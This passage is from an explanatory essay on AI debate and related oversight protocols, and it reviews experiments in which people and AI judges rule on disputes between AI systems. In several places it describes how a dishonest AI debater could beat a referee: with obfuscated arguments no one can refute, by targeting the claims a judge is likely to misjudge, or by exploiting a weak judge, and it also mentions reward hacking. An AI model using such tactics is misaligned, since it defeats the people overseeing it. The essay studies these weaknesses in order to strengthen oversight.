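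In this case, the referee reads five bits to settle a question about three votes, so she would do better to count the votes herself. Debate saves her work when the circuit is large, because doubling the circuit adds only one bit to what she reads. For a circuit with a billion gates, she reads 30 bits to find the gate and three to check it, or 33 in total.

The same method can shorten the referee's own work. If a debate would require her to do a long calculation at the end, the proposer can write out that calculation and the challenger can point to an error in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for every problem in PSPACE, the referee needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. No debate can do much better when the answer depends on all *n* input bits. With *b* yes-or-no readings, each of which can depend on the earlier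 ones, a referee can reach fewer than 2ᵇ different places, so she needs at least log₂(*n*) readings. Choosing them at random would reduce that number by at most about three.

For an input of a million bits, this minimum is about 20 readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the referee needs only about that many, whatever the complexity of the problem. That seems too optimistic, because their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the bound is 43 readings.

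### What the bits leave out

The bound limits only how much the referee has to read. In the billion-gate example, the proposer has to write a billion values and the challenger has to check them, so watching takes as much work as in any other scheme.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of the referee's time. Thirty-three bits is about four typed characters, but the disputed step could be whether a trial has a clear flaw. Her answer takes one bit to record, although she may need an afternoon with the paper to reach it. If she has only an hour, the debate needs to end on a smaller question.

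The proof also assumes a fixed function and a circuit that everyone knows. The written procedure for the coating section comes close to meeting this requirement, because it specifies which trials to include and how to count them. The claim that a coating "solves most of the degradation problem" has no such circuit, because the two sides can read "most" differently. Someone has to set a standard for "most" before debate can locate an error in how it was applied.

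The debaters in this proof also have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open questions, including what happens when the debaters have limited power, when the computation includes a person's judgement, and when the referee is itself a language model whose workings the debaters can't see.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A challenger with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

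The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and widely used encryption depends on this. A dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime. It sorts all the possible factors into ten groups and claims that none contains an actual factor.

At least one of these ten claims is false, and both sides know it. The challenger has to pick the group that contains a factor, but it can't do so reliably without factoring the number. If it picks wrongly, the proposer splits that group into ten smaller ones, all of which are free of factors. The debate ends with one candidate, and the referee divides the number by it and finds that it isn't a factor. She would get the same result if the number were prime.

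Although the referee could run the fast test herself in this case, few real questions have such a test, and the rules of this debate let her check only the last step. The result contradicts the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the liar here needs very little computing and an honest opponent needs far too much.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument. The proposer can't use an argument that depends on a complete list of trial divisions, because the list would be far too long to write. But an honest proposer also can't save effort by expanding only the disputed part. For a large software change, it would have to document why every piece of code works before anyone had asked about it.

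### Betting on where the flaw is

In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps the splitting but no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger becomes an *estimator*, and a round goes as follows:

1. The proposer splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how probable each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. The proposer picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
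4. The debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person's judgement settles whether the probability was off and in which direction.

If the proposer correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the error, and if it names the wrong direction, it loses in proportion. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely. It therefore gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but the proposer needs all ten to be true, and the estimator gives that no chance.

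The proposer now has to pick a subclaim. If it says that 90% is too low and a person checks the subclaim at once, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The average is also zero if it says that 90% is too high. So the proposer also gains nothing, on average, from a flaw it can't find. At the start of the debate, it receives another reward that depends on the probability the estimator assigns to the main claim, and here that reward is zero too.

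An honest proposer can still beat an estimator who assigns low probabilities to the proposer's true claims. If the estimator does this until the end, the person's judgement shows that its estimates were too low. If it switches to honest estimates partway through, they contradict its earlier ones. The rewards grow each round, so the proposer gains more from catching the estimator than it lost earlier.

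This works only if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. The same arithmetic applies if eight of twelve trials favour the coating. The majority disappears if two of those eight are wrong. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight is wrong with probability one-quarter, but the conclusion changes with probability 1, which is four times as high, so *ρ* is 4.

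A chain of twelve steps that must all be correct is less stable. If exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has a one-in-twelve chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so *ρ* is 12. Mathematical proofs have this form, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

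The estimator can defeat a true argument that isn't stable enough. The protocol then still protects the user from false claims, but it rejects some correct ones. Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With twelve subclaims per round and five rounds, a challenger who picks subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 250,000 debates. With *ρ* equal to 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after on the order of 4⁵ debates, or about 1,000.

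The theorem guarantees an estimator that needs computing power "comparable" to the proposer's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, which nobody could do in practice, so developers would have to hope that training finds a similar one.

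The guarantee holds on average over many questions. It gives the proposer a reason to learn to answer correctly, but the payoff from a single debate is a noisy signal. That is acceptable for training a model, but a client deciding whether a firm loses its bond over one report needs a more reliable verdict. The theory is also still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

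### Random checks without a challenger

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider these assumptions unrealistic and ask what a referee can do with a single AI system she doesn't trust.

The protocol assumes the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a share *ε* of the oracle's answers is wrong. The proposer records every question for the oracle along with the answer it used, and commits to this list with a Merkle tree. The proposer then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation, using these answers, leads to the claimed result. The proof can't show that the answers match what a person would say, so the referee checks 2/*ε* of them, chosen at random, by asking a person the same questions.

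If *ε* is 5%, she checks 40 answers chosen at random. When more than 5% of the answers are wrong, she has less than a 14% chance of missing all the wrong ones, and checking 80 answers lowers that chance to less than 2%. When 5% or fewer are wrong, the result is correct even if she misses them. She needs the same number of checks whether the list contains a thousand answers or a billion.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that, without robustness, no such method works for every computation. Intuitively, if the result depends on every answer being right and the answers follow no pattern, the referee has to check them all. One check can be enough when the answers follow a strict mathematical pattern, which Chen and colleagues prove for oracles that a low-degree polynomial can describe. Two different such polynomials agree at only a few points, so checking a random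 point will almost certainly expose a false one. They suggest encoding a database in this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement has it.

A contract shows what robustness rules out. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract with 1,000 clauses, and a lawyer has time to read 20 of them. If she picks them at random, her chance of missing a fault depends on how widely it is spread:

| Fault | Chance that 20 random clauses miss it | What a challenger can show her |
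|---|---|---|
| 50 bad clauses | 35% | Any one of them |
| One fatal clause | 98% | That clause |
| Two clauses that contradict each other | 99.96% | Both clauses |

A judge would have to read 900 of the 1,000 clauses to have a nine in ten chance of catching a single fatal one. A challenger who has already found it can identify it in ten bits, and the judge then reads only that clause. This is the best case for having a challenger, but it relies on somebody having read all 1,000 clauses carefully enough to find the fault.

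Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless mistakes, but not with the contract. If three people judge each clause, there are 3,000 answers, and a dishonest proposer only has to falsify two of them to hide the fatal clause. The computation is then robust to only one wrong answer in 3,000, so the formula gives 6,000 checks, twice the number of answers.

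The coating section falls in between. If its conclusion is based on a count of many trials, it may still hold even if a few were misjudged, and random checks would work well. If the conclusion depends on the one large trial at 45 °C, a random check would probably miss the problem, and the company would want a challenger.

### When the last question is an experiment

A laboratory can also serve as the oracle. Canetti and colleagues designed *refereed learning* to find the better of two predictive models with one experiment. Its simplest version tests the models on a random sample, but this fails if they differ only in rare cases.

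Suppose 30 yes-or-no choices define a cell design, which gives about a billion designs, and the two models disagree about only 1,000 of them. A random sample of 1,000 designs would contain none of these 99.9% of the time. To find them, the referee uses the two competing parties to count:

1. One party claims that the models disagree on 1,000 designs, 600 in the first half of the list and 400 in the second.
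2. If the total is false, at least one of the two halves must be false as well. The other party names a false half, and the first party splits that half in the same way.
3. After 30 rounds, one design is left. The referee runs both models on it and sees whether the first party lied.

Once she can trust such counts, she can draw disagreements at random. She picks a number between 1 and 1,000, say 731, and asks for the 731st disagreement on the list. To check the answer, she has the parties count the disagreements before it. As in the simplest version, the parties then report the true values, and one experiment settles any difference.

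If each prediction is either right or wrong, she gets a model whose error rate is at most 1 + *ε* times that of the better one, except for a small chance of failure that she can set in advance. The sample she needs grows with 1/*ε*². If some errors matter more than others, the guaranteed factor rises to about three. With help from only one party, she would need the true value for almost every design to do as well.

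The parties do the work instead, and they may have to run both models on every possible design. Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of designs. Canetti and colleagues prove that this exponential work is unavoidable in general, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The parties can avoid it in special cases, such as when everyone knows that each model uses only a few of the choices.

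### Referees who make mistakes

Most of these proofs assume that the referee carries out her one small check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops this assumption for the case where a person questions a single AI system.

Suppose a check, done correctly, lets a false claim pass with probability at most *q*, and the person checking does it correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then fails the check with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so it passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as it fails one check, and accepts it once it has passed enough checks.

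The paper's example is an organiser who reviews a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. This works poorly when only one requirement fails. If there are 1,000 requirements and the organiser never makes a mistake, she needs about 3,000 random checks to limit the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, so it would be quicker to check every requirement once.

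Stronger checks need fewer rounds, but the reviewer's mistakes then matter more. If a check exposes a false claim half the time and the reviewer does it correctly 95% of the time, five passes in a row bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. But a true claim must also pass all five checks, and the theory guarantees only a 77% chance of that, even if the AI system answers every question well. Bringing the risk below 1% takes eight passes, which lowers the guarantee for a true claim to 66%. Zhang and colleagues find that splitting a review into smaller checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a mistake. Their simulations used AI models on both sides, so the value of *c* for real reviewers is still unknown.

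In a debate, the referee makes one ruling instead of several. If her mistakes are random and she is right 95% of the time, the honest side wins 95% of the time, provided it can find the flaw in a false claim. But the debaters choose the question, and a dishonest one will look for one she is likely to get wrong. Suppose the referee is a lawyer judging a contract whose 1,000 clauses are all sound, and she would misread 50 of them as faulty. A challenger who can predict her mistakes can pick one of those 50 clauses and win every time, even though the lawyer judges 95% of the clauses correctly.

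The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues leaves open whether debate can work when the oracle gives wrong answers to a limited but arbitrary set of questions. The referee could ask more people about the disputed clause, but this helps only if most of them don't make the same mistake.

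## What have experiments with disputes over text found?

Experimenters need questions whose answers they already know to measure how often a referee rules correctly, so most have used programs, puzzles or short factual questions. The closest match to the battery report is a study in which specialists checked research reports written by AI agents.

### Specialists who rule on challenges

Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students in five fields, including control theory and public health. Each student wrote six research questions about a narrow area in which they had published. Three AI research tools answered the questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, so probably only five students contributed to it.

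Checking every claim would have taken too long, so the team picked about 40 sentences from each report, favouring those that mattered to the conclusion and those that an AI checker doubted. The students searched the literature and labelled each sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A sentence failed if any part lacked support.

To score the students, the team hid 143 test claims among the sentences. It made 120 by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. One error swapped the names of two papers, so each was credited with the other's finding. Another changed one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called a trait the primary factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one of several. The other 23 claims were true and narrow, such as a single statistic with a citation. An AI model and then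 a person confirmed that the source supported each of these.

Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were planted errors. Only 23 claims were true, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes came from accepting a planted error. Their full pay depended on passing the hidden test, so they had good reason to be careful.

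Three rounds of challenges followed. In each, an AI agent judged the same sentences. Wherever it disagreed with the current label, it submitted its own verdict and evidence, and the student decided which side had the stronger case. The students did not know how good the agent was. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first challenge round, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

The percentages that Huang and colleagues report for individual decisions match the first of these rounds, and they convert into these counts:

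| Student's first label | Agent's verdict | Test claims | Student right after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |

The students improved only where the agent made a correct challenge. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong, so a second look alone does not seem to have helped.

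As referees, the students upheld 80% of the correct challenges and 17% of the mistaken ones. These rates are close to those of the imperfect referee in the earlier example, who ruled against 80% of false outputs and 20% of true ones, and whose errors made large bonds expensive for honest writers. The agent was also trying to be right. The study did not test a dishonest challenger, which could look for claims that the student was likely to misjudge and might win far more than 17% of its false challenges.

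It's also hard to say why accuracy kept rising in the later rounds, because the agents became stronger each time, ending with one built on GPT-5, while the students became more familiar with the reports.

### What the test claims leave out

Each planted error is confined to a single sentence and the true claims are narrow, so the test can't measure whether a student would notice that a report omits the largest trial or gives too much weight to small ones. The team also excluded opinions and speculation from the labelling, so the 90.9% score is weak evidence of how well specialists would judge a claim like "a surface coating solves most of the degradation problem".

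The other sentences in the test set come from real reports, but they have no independently known answers. When the students labelled these sentences again about a month later, while able to see the agents' verdicts, they agreed with their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. This measures the students' consistency and doesn't show that their labels were correct.

For some of these sentences, a checker may have to do more than confirm that the cited paper says the same thing. One report claimed that some researchers train special models to judge long texts, and cited a paper that says so. The AI checker read the paper and accepted the claim. The human reviewer rejected it because the work the paper describes used existing models and trained none.

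Huang and colleagues' project took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, including a set the team labelled itself. They give no average time per claim, but this comes to at least 25 minutes over all rounds. The first, unaided round took 65.5% of the experts' time on the test set. After that, the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247 and 182. By the last round, a ruling took about 30% as long as an original label.

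Ruling on a challenge is therefore faster than checking a claim from scratch, but the students did both. Starting from an AI agent's labels and asking specialists to rule only on disputes could save time, but the study doesn't show how accurate the specialists would be without having done the first round.

### Replacing the specialist with an AI auditor

Huang and colleagues also had AI agents rule on disputes. Each of three agents first labelled the test claims alone, then ruled on its disagreements with another agent. In every pairing, the resulting labels were more accurate than the other agent's own. They were about as accurate when a weak agent ruled on its disagreements with a strong one as when the strong agent ruled. The team concludes that accuracy was limited more by the evidence the agents had found than by their skill in ruling on it.

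So an AI auditor could probably do much of the specialist's work for errors confined to a sentence. Pairing an AI auditor with a human referee made little difference to accuracy. When the team accepted a change only if both the student and an AI auditor approved it, accuracy rose from 86% to 88% in the second round of challenges but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third.

The team plans to rely mainly on AI auditors for future updates and to bring experts back once accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. Without expert review, the labels could gradually come to reflect the tendencies of the agents that propose and approve the changes.

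A similar problem affects the score of the team's own AI checker. It agreed with the final labels on 83.4% of test claims, at $1.16 per claim, while FIRE, SAFE, VeriScore and another older method agreed on 52.5–58.5%. But versions of the same checker acted as challengers in the last two rounds, and their accepted challenges are reflected in those labels, so the comparison favours it, though its lead may be real.

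### Mathematics without an answer key

Marro and colleagues tried to rank AI models without knowing the correct answers. Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, which gave 352 questions. The other seven models answered each question, giving 2,464 answers. The model that wrote the question then acted as challenger.

The challenger wins if an answer is incorrect or too obscure to check. If the question is ill-posed, it is dropped and neither side scores. To stop models from asking questions they couldn't answer themselves, a question was admitted only if its author's own answer survived challenges from all the other models. This left 1,897 pairs, each consisting of a question and a model answering it.

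Each side could argue for up to five turns before the uninvolved models voted as judges. A unanimous vote settled the dispute, and human referees decided the rest. The challengers disputed 618 answers, and the judges unanimously upheld 566 of those objections. The referees ruled on only 61 disputes in the main run, or 186 including preliminary work. Their rulings took about 90 person-hours, or roughly half an hour each if that figure covers all 186. The referees had a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, could use AI tools, and could skip questions outside their competence.

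The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the models' scores in three mathematics contests, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. It barely changed when AI models replaced the human referees. Even with weak referees such as GPT-3.5, the correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.98.

That is not strong evidence that a weak referee is enough, because people had decided so few disputes that replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking. The models also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so much of their order was never in doubt. Agreement on individual disputes is more informative, and Marro and colleagues report that it was consistently high, even for the weak models.

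Their data can also reveal errors that every challenger missed. If two surviving answers to the same question contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Of 3,779 pairs, 160 (4.2%) were contradictory. The share was 14–18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. The true number of missed errors could be higher, because two wrong answers can agree. The count also depends on the judgment of an AI model, GPT-5.4, which decided which answers were incompatible.

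Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics, where wrong answers often have a witness, and leave open whether the method would work for policy analysis or creative writing. Most of their sample questions resemble university coursework, such as finding the singular points of a curve, so trained people could follow the disputes. The method is meant for problems that nobody can fully follow, a situation the experiments only simulated by using weak AI referees.

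### Debates before weaker judges

In debate experiments, the referee is usually called the judge. The standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the early results as mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates of this kind also helped weaker AI judges, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently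 better than letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) improved judges' accuracy by training a debater against copies of itself.

Results may also depend on how much stronger the debaters are than the judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden flaws in code, and a war game. It rated players with Elo scores, as in chess, and considered chains in which each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap in ratings, but success in every game declined as the supervised system became stronger.

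Elasky and colleagues ran their own experiment on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as challenger, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem and solution, so the debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. A judge who approves everything gets a low score. The results varied widely among the five pairs of models:

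| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain of debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% → 31% |
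| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% → 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairs, the judge itself nearly always worked through the solution. In the other two, it checked less after reading a challenger's argument and tended to summarise what the two sides had written.

In the two pairs where debate failed, the challenger was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

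Where debate worked, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Useful challenges often contained a witness, such as an input on which the program fails.

Argument after the opening statements made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. For programming problems, adding a second advocate for the proposer did not close the gap either. A client could therefore save money by asking for one independent criticism and skipping the replies.

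This shortcut may be less safe with a dishonest challenger. Nobody in the experiment had to defend a position they thought was wrong. In the successful pairs, judges scored within three points of the challenger, so the judges may have been following a reliable adviser more than deciding between two sides.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate on questions where the judge had no program to run and no passage to read. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics. For one pair, the judge had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

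The study included five experiments with 507 human participants in total. In each experiment, about half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They chose a statement before and after the debate, which showed whether the debate changed their minds in the right direction.

In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. The percentages are consistent with 38 and then 53 of 92 people answering correctly. The margin of error for a group that size is about ten points, so the final score alone is not clearly better than guessing between two statements. The group also started below 50%, so some of the gain may reflect an unlucky start.

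Other results make it more likely that the benefit is real. In another experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it in a group. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% before the discussion began, though this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When the team pooled these participants with the main group, 61% of the final answers were correct, which would be unlikely if everyone were guessing.

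It is less clear that debate beats consultancy. The score of people who questioned a single AI consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, ending nine points below that of the main debate group. But judging by the percentages, the consultancy group probably had only about 80 people, so chance could easily explain the gap.

Combining several judges' answers helped more than discussion. When the team grouped judges' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This was a new analysis of existing answers, so it still needs a separate test. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

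The AI judges had much less room to improve, since most of the larger ones chose the true statement at least 85% of the time before any debate. After debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not quite statistically significant. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance.

The team also instructed AI judges to begin with a true or a false belief and then discuss the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time, but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models did improve with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of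 models.

Some researchers have also used debate to train models. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that this led to less *reward hacking* than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

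### Evidence or argument?

These studies differ in what the judge could check, which may explain much of the difference in their results:

| Study | What the judge could check | Effect of the dispute | Source of the known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates over a hidden text, 2023–24 | Evidence from the text | Better than consultancy | Reading-comprehension questions |
| Huang and colleagues | Papers and other sources | From 60.8% to 90.9% | Planted errors and confirmed citations |
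| Marro and colleagues | One alleged error in a solution | No comparison without disputes | None; contest scores as an outside comparison |
| Elasky and colleagues | The whole problem and solution | 7 to 16 points in three pairs, none in two | Software tests and puzzle solutions |
| Carro and colleagues | Only the arguments and their own knowledge | From 41.3% to 57.6% for people, mixed for AI judges | Statements written by the team |

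Disputes seem to help mainly by giving the judge something to check. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, students corrected errors only when an agent brought a correct challenge, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, longer arguments did not help the judges. In the early debates, the advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could also read the text, so much of that advantage had come from the evidence the debaters passed on.

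Carro and colleagues' experiment is the strongest evidence for argument alone, but the debaters may have helped by telling people facts they didn't know. The AI judges, who probably knew most of these facts already, benefited less. Argument among identical AI judges did not tend to move them towards the truth.

No study isolates the effect of what the judge could check, because the tasks, judges and debaters changed too. A direct test would give two groups of judges the same arguments and let only one group open the sources.

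The answers used to score judges can also be wrong, in which case a judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 29 cases in which their checker disagreed with the expert labels in SciFact, an established collection of scientific claims. In 12 of them, the evidence supplied with the claim did not support its label. Carro and colleagues say that no domain expert verified their statements.

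An experiment can't score a referee's ruling on whether a coating solves "most" of a problem, because nobody has an answer key for that claim. But a team could test for omissions by deleting the 45 °C trial from a sound report on coatings, then checking whether challengers find the gap and the referee accepts that it matters. None of these experiments planted an omission like this.
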